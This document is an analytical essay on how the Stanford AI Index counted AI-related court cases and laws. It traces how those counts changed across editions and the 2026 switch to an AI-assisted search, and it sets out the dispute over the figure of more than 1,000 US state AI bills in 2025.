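According to the chapter, the majority of the 2022 cases originated in California, Illinois and New York, but those states' counts of 23, 17 and 11 add up to 51 of 110, or 46%. The AI Index 2023 plausibly links the Illinois count to the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts how companies collect and store data such as face scans. If so, the Illinois cases show the effect of a 2008 law that regulates some uses of AI without being about AI.

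The chapter profiles three cases, only one of them from 2022.

In *Duerr v. Bradley University*, students at a private university in Illinois had to take online exams supervised by Respondus Monitor, a program that uses AI. They argued that the university had broken the state's biometric privacy act. The act exempts financial institutions, and the court dismissed the case because it held that the university's lending activities made it one under federal law. The court would have had to decide whether the university was exempt even if the program had used no AI.

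*Flores v. Stanford* has more to do with AI. People denied release by the New York parole board sued the board, which had used COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, tried to keep confidential details of the program from one of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses. The court found that the details were relevant and that disclosing them posed little competitive risk to Northpointe, so it ordered disclosure with confidentiality protections. This allowed the expert to examine how the program worked, but the ruling didn't settle whether the board may use such a program.

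The third case, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, concerned a 29-year-old man who died from heroin laced with fentanyl. His mother alleged that he had found the dealer through the company's social network, whose algorithm had recommended drug-related discussion groups to him. US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court decided that this protection applied because recommending the groups did not make the company a creator of their content.

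The chapter attributes all three rulings to federal courts of appeals, for the Seventh, Second and Ninth Circuits. They appear instead to come from district courts, the trial courts one level below, in the Central District of Illinois, the Southern District of New York and the Northern District of California. The subject matter fits, since trial judges normally handle disputes over what to show an expert witness. The difference matters because an appeals court's decision binds every federal district court in its circuit, while a district court's decision does not bind other courts. The Ninth Circuit upheld the *Dyroff* decision in 2019, but the chapter gives the date of the 2017 district court ruling.

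The AI Index did not continue this count. The policy chapters of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions have no section on court cases and do not include the promised list of the most relevant ones. The figure of 110 also predates most of the lawsuits over generative AI, such as those by authors and artists against companies that trained models on their work. George Washington University's AI Litigation Database is a better source for more recent litigation because it follows individual lawsuits from the first complaint.

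## What recounts of the laws found

The most direct test of the law count came from the AI Index team itself. For the 2024 edition, two coders sorted the laws by how relevant they were to AI, and a third settled any disagreements. Stanford HAI used three levels:

- A law of high relevance is fundamentally about AI policy. The edition's example is the AI Training Act.
- A law of medium relevance contains significant AI provisions but has a broader purpose. The example is the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, which has sections on performance metrics for AI and on the Defense Department's AI capabilities.
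- A law of low relevance mentions AI only in passing. The example is an American spending act for 2019 that encouraged agencies to consider workforce training in fields such as cybersecurity, energy and AI.

The coders also sorted the laws of medium and high relevance by approach. They labeled a law expansive if it aims to build up a country's AI capabilities, for instance with a network of public supercomputers, and restrictive if it limits how people may use AI, for instance with rules on facial recognition. A law could get both labels or neither.

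| Year | All laws | Low | Medium | High | Expansive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| 2021 | 30 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 2022 | 39 | 18 | 17 | 4 | 17 | 7 |
| 2023 | 28 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

By this coding, nearly half of the 39 laws for 2022 mention AI only in passing, and four are mainly about it. Seven restrict its use. Only 21 laws were relevant enough to code as expansive or restrictive, but those labels add up to 24, so at least three laws got both.

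The recounts weaken the case for treating the count as a sign of regulatory momentum. Between 2021 and 2022 the total rose by nine laws, eight of them of low relevance. The number of laws of medium or high relevance grew quickly from 1 in 2016 to 18 in 2020, but it had been almost flat for three years by the time the 2023 chapter appeared. It was 20 in 2021, 21 in 2022 and 20 in 2023.

The same coding also shows that laws of low relevance to AI accounted for ten of the eleven laws in the fall from 39 to 28 in 2023. Legislatures passed laws that dealt substantially with AI nearly as often as before. It would therefore be wrong to read either the rise to 2022 as a surge in regulation or the fall in 2023 as a retreat.

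A law can be highly relevant to AI without regulating anybody, as the AI Training Act shows. Of the 21 more relevant laws for 2022, 7 were mainly about economics and public finance, which Stanford HAI attributes to legislatures putting AI provisions in budget bills.

The rise in restrictive laws, however, is better evidence of growing regulation than the headline count. Stanford HAI saw "a growing shift toward restrictive legislation", and the annual count of restrictive laws rose each year, from one in 2019 to five in 2020 and eight in 2023, while expansive laws fell from 17 to 13 in 2023. But after 2020 the count of restrictive laws grew by only one a year across 128 countries, and the category includes limits on police use of AI as well as limits on companies.

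The 2024 edition also began to fill one of the count's main gaps by searching for agency regulations in the United States and the European Union. It found 25 for the United States in 2023, of which 14 mention AI only in passing. The 2026 edition counts 58 for the United States in 2025, including 28 from the Executive Office of the President. According to Stanford HAI, these include an executive order that told agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under President Biden's 2023 AI order, so an order to remove regulations also raises the count.

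### New totals for old years

Stanford HAI published no relevance coding of the world's AI laws in the next two editions, but it kept changing the count.

| Edition | Countries | Period | Total laws | Laws in 2022 | Laws in final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 127 | 2016–22 | 123 | 37 | 37 |
| 2024 | 128 | 2016–23 | 148 | 39 | 28 |
| 2025 | 114 | 2016–24 | 204 | more than 40 | 40 |
| 2026 | G20 only | 2016–25 | 96 | – | 11 |

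The figures of 128 and 114 leave out Hong Kong and Macao, which the team also searched and which the figure of 127 includes. The 2025 edition gives no number for 2022, but it ranks 2024, with 40 laws, second after 2022. The total of 96 for the 2026 edition is the sum of the bars in its country chart.

The number for 2022 has therefore risen twice since the 2023 chapter, which fits the earlier conclusion that the original search missed laws. South Korea, for example, had 5 laws for 2016–22 in the 2023 edition. In the 2024 edition it had 11, only 3 of them from 2023, so the team must have found 3 more from the earlier years. For a few countries, the count for earlier years fell. Britain had 6 laws in the 2023 edition and passed 3 in 2023, but its total in the 2024 edition was 8. One British law was no longer counted, perhaps because Parliament had repealed it.

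The total of 148 is itself uncertain, since the yearly figures in the same edition add up to 152.

The jump to 204 is harder to explain. The 40 laws from 2024 account for most of it, but at least a dozen more must come from earlier years, even though the team had dropped countries such as Colombia, Georgia and Iran because it had trouble with some legislative databases. Stanford HAI attributes the difference from previous editions to its shorter list of countries, which could only lower the total. Some of the extra laws were Russian. The 2024 edition counted 10 Russian laws and the 2025 edition counted 20, only 7 of which were from 2024.

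Two of the five laws that the 2025 edition describes in detail show how the boundaries of the count had become blurred.

The count includes a Belgian royal decree that sets up a committee to advise the federal government on AI. The Belgian government issues royal decrees under the king's signature, without a vote in parliament. The edition's appendix limits the count to laws passed by a legislature, so the decree should not qualify. The team may have included it because Belgium's online database of legislation contains decrees as well as laws. If the team also counted other decrees, Belgium's total of 18, the fourth highest in the world, is too high relative to countries such as China, whose agency rules the team left out.

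The other is a French law from October 2021 that merged two media regulators into one, called ARCOM, and strengthened measures against online piracy. It did not cover AI until a second law amended it in 2024 to let ARCOM use AI to monitor digital platforms. Under a rule in the 2025 appendix, a law that is later amended to include AI counts in the year of the amendment, so the 2021 law appears among those of 2024.

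The rule is sensible because, without it, someone searching an up-to-date version of the French text would find the phrase and conclude that France had passed an AI law in 2021. The appendix of the 2024 edition has no such rule, so the earlier counts may have put some laws in the wrong year in countries whose databases merge amendments into older statutes. The French example also shows that a law can qualify just by giving a public body permission to use a tool.

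### The 2026 method

For the 2026 edition, the AI Index replaced its own search with data from Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital policy around the world. Stanford HAI describes the process in four stages:

1. An AI agent that operates a web browser visits a fixed set of legislative websites and searches for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language.
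2. Google's Gemini model reads each document, judges whether it is AI-relevant legislation, and identifies its type, such as a law, a regulation or a strategy. The system discards documents below a set level of relevance.
3. Gemini reads the remaining documents again and records details such as the sectors affected, the law's aims and its official number, which helps to remove duplicates.
4. Gemini extracts the passages that support its decisions, so that people can check them.

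The AI Index team then reviewed every law on the resulting list by hand.

Unlike the original method, this one can find laws that govern AI under another name and reject laws that mention AI only in passing. However, the team reviews only the laws that reached the list, so it would not have seen a law that the agent overlooked or Gemini wrongly discarded. The new count is also harder for outsiders to repeat, because a different AI model, or a later version of the same one, may judge some laws differently.

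The change had very uneven effects on individual countries:

| Country | 2025 edition (2016–24) | 2026 edition (2016–25) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

The second column covers an extra year, so if the method were the same, every figure in it should be at least as high as in the first, apart from the occasional repeal. Besides America's, four of the nine figures are lower than before. Russia's figure changed most. The 2025 edition ranked Russia joint second and reported that it passed more AI-related laws in 2024 than any other country. A year later, Stanford HAI cited Russia as an example of a country that had passed "very few, if any" AI-specific laws.

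The relevance test may have removed Russian laws that only mention AI, or the browser agent may have had trouble with Russian websites. The published figures don't show which. Japan's six extra laws include its 2025 act to promote AI research and use, and the broader search terms may account for others.

The American total looks stable by comparison, but the two methods may have counted different American laws. The new method could have dropped several laws that mention AI in passing and added several others that the phrase search had missed.

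The 2026 edition warns that the number of AI laws does not show how significant they are. Two of its examples from 2025 each add one to their country's total but do very different things. The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Japan's act mainly promotes AI and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister.

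The G20 figures suggest that AI lawmaking peaked before 2025, so the edition is less careful about the trend when its overview states that legislative activity "continued to grow at every level". If the G20 countries passed 96 laws altogether, with none in 2016 and 11 in 2025, they averaged almost 11 a year in between. The early years were presumably quiet, so at least one later year must have had more than 11.

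### Laws in the American states

The growth in American state laws is much clearer. The 2023 edition counted 21 for 2022. The 2024 edition counted 38 for 2023, and the 2025 edition raised that to 49. The totals are 131 for 2024 and 150 for 2025. California passed 20 of the laws in 2025, Texas 12 and New York 10. Only Missouri and Rhode Island had passed none by the end of that year.

The 2026 edition contradicts itself about what these figures include. A footnote in the policy chapter limits the count to laws whose final text contains "artificial intelligence". The appendix says the team also included laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a company that follows state legislation, even if they lacked the phrase. If the team started doing this only for 2025, part of the increase from 131 to 150 would come from the wider search.

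The state laws that the AI Index describes vary as much as the national ones. Colorado's 2024 act requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although the state later postponed key compliance dates to mid-2026. A New York law from the same year requires social media companies to publish their terms of service. A Massachusetts act allocates $1.26 billion to information technology, including $25 million for AI in state government, and nothing to regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 restricts the state's power to regulate by requiring any limit on the lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

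### The dispute over 1,000 state bills

Counts of state bills became a political issue in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban often pointed out that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year. The Senate removed the ban from a large spending bill on 1 July. A week later, the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) described the bills as a "legislative tsunami" and called all of them regulatory.

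In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler estimated that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, which would leave about 60 of 1,000. He also noted that roughly 80% of state bills never become law. If the 60 passed at the usual rate, about a dozen would become law. He thought no more than 40 or so proposals a year mattered for the development of the most advanced AI.

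These estimates are rough and narrow in scope. Many bills regulate businesses that use AI, such as employers and insurers, rather than the companies that develop it. The news site PYMNTS reported that about 450 of the 2025 bills aimed to regulate private actors. That is far more than Adler's 60 but less than half the number cited in the debate.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reached a similar conclusion to Adler's. In *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he called the vast majority of the 2025 proposals harmless, citing bills to set up study committees as an example. But in the version on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the first bills of 2026 made a true patchwork of state AI laws possible and "perhaps even likely". He planned to examine a few bills on each theme instead of relying on the total.

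Other researchers narrowed the count. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) included only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* used the think tank's own database, up to 27 June. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More than 1000 AI bills later*, kept the broad definition. Their figures for 2025 differ enormously:

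| Source | Bills proposed | Laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | – | 150 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | more than 1,000 | about 100 |
| Brookings, to 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 11 |

The last figure covers bills that directly affect the private sector, and another nine bills were awaiting a governor's decision when the Future of Privacy Forum published its report. Different dates explain some of the other differences, but most must come from different definitions of an AI bill.

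The sources differ even on which states are active. Consumer Federation of America (2025) listed Georgia among the leading states for AI bills signed into law in 2025. The AI Index's cumulative count for Georgia was three at the end of both 2024 and 2025, so by that count the state passed none in 2025.

ACLU (2026) examined what state bills were about, using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they tend to share. It found that many of the bills dealt with generative AI or set up task forces. This kind of summary is more informative than a total, but it cannot show whether a particular bill would bind anyone.

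### The case for simple counts

A simple count takes little work, is easy to repeat, and can be consistent. Stanford HAI defends its filter for state laws as consistent, while admitting that the results are probably incomplete. If a count overstates regulation by about the same proportion every year, it can still show the trend correctly.

Some evidence supports this view. IAPP's *US state AI legislation* describes a tracker that covers only bills on AI governance across many sectors, and even this much narrower count has risen year after year. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa argue that the volume of bills shows that AI has become a matter of governance as well as technology. That modest conclusion and the AI Index's claim about policymakers' interest would both still hold if Adler's objections were correct.

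The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) described more than 800 bills introduced by 20 March 2026 as "regulatory interest", though the total includes bills that regulate nothing. Later that year, *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited a tally of more than 1,500. The two figures don't measure how fast interest grew, because they may come from different trackers and legislatures introduce bills throughout their sessions.

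The relevance coding also shows that the error in the AI Index's law count varied from year to year. Laws of low relevance made up 33% of the total in 2021, 46% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. This variation hardly affects the large rise since 2016, but it means the count can't show whether legislatures were more active in 2022 than in 2021. The AI Index also changed its list of countries in every edition after 2023 and its whole method in 2026, so a trend is best taken from a single edition.
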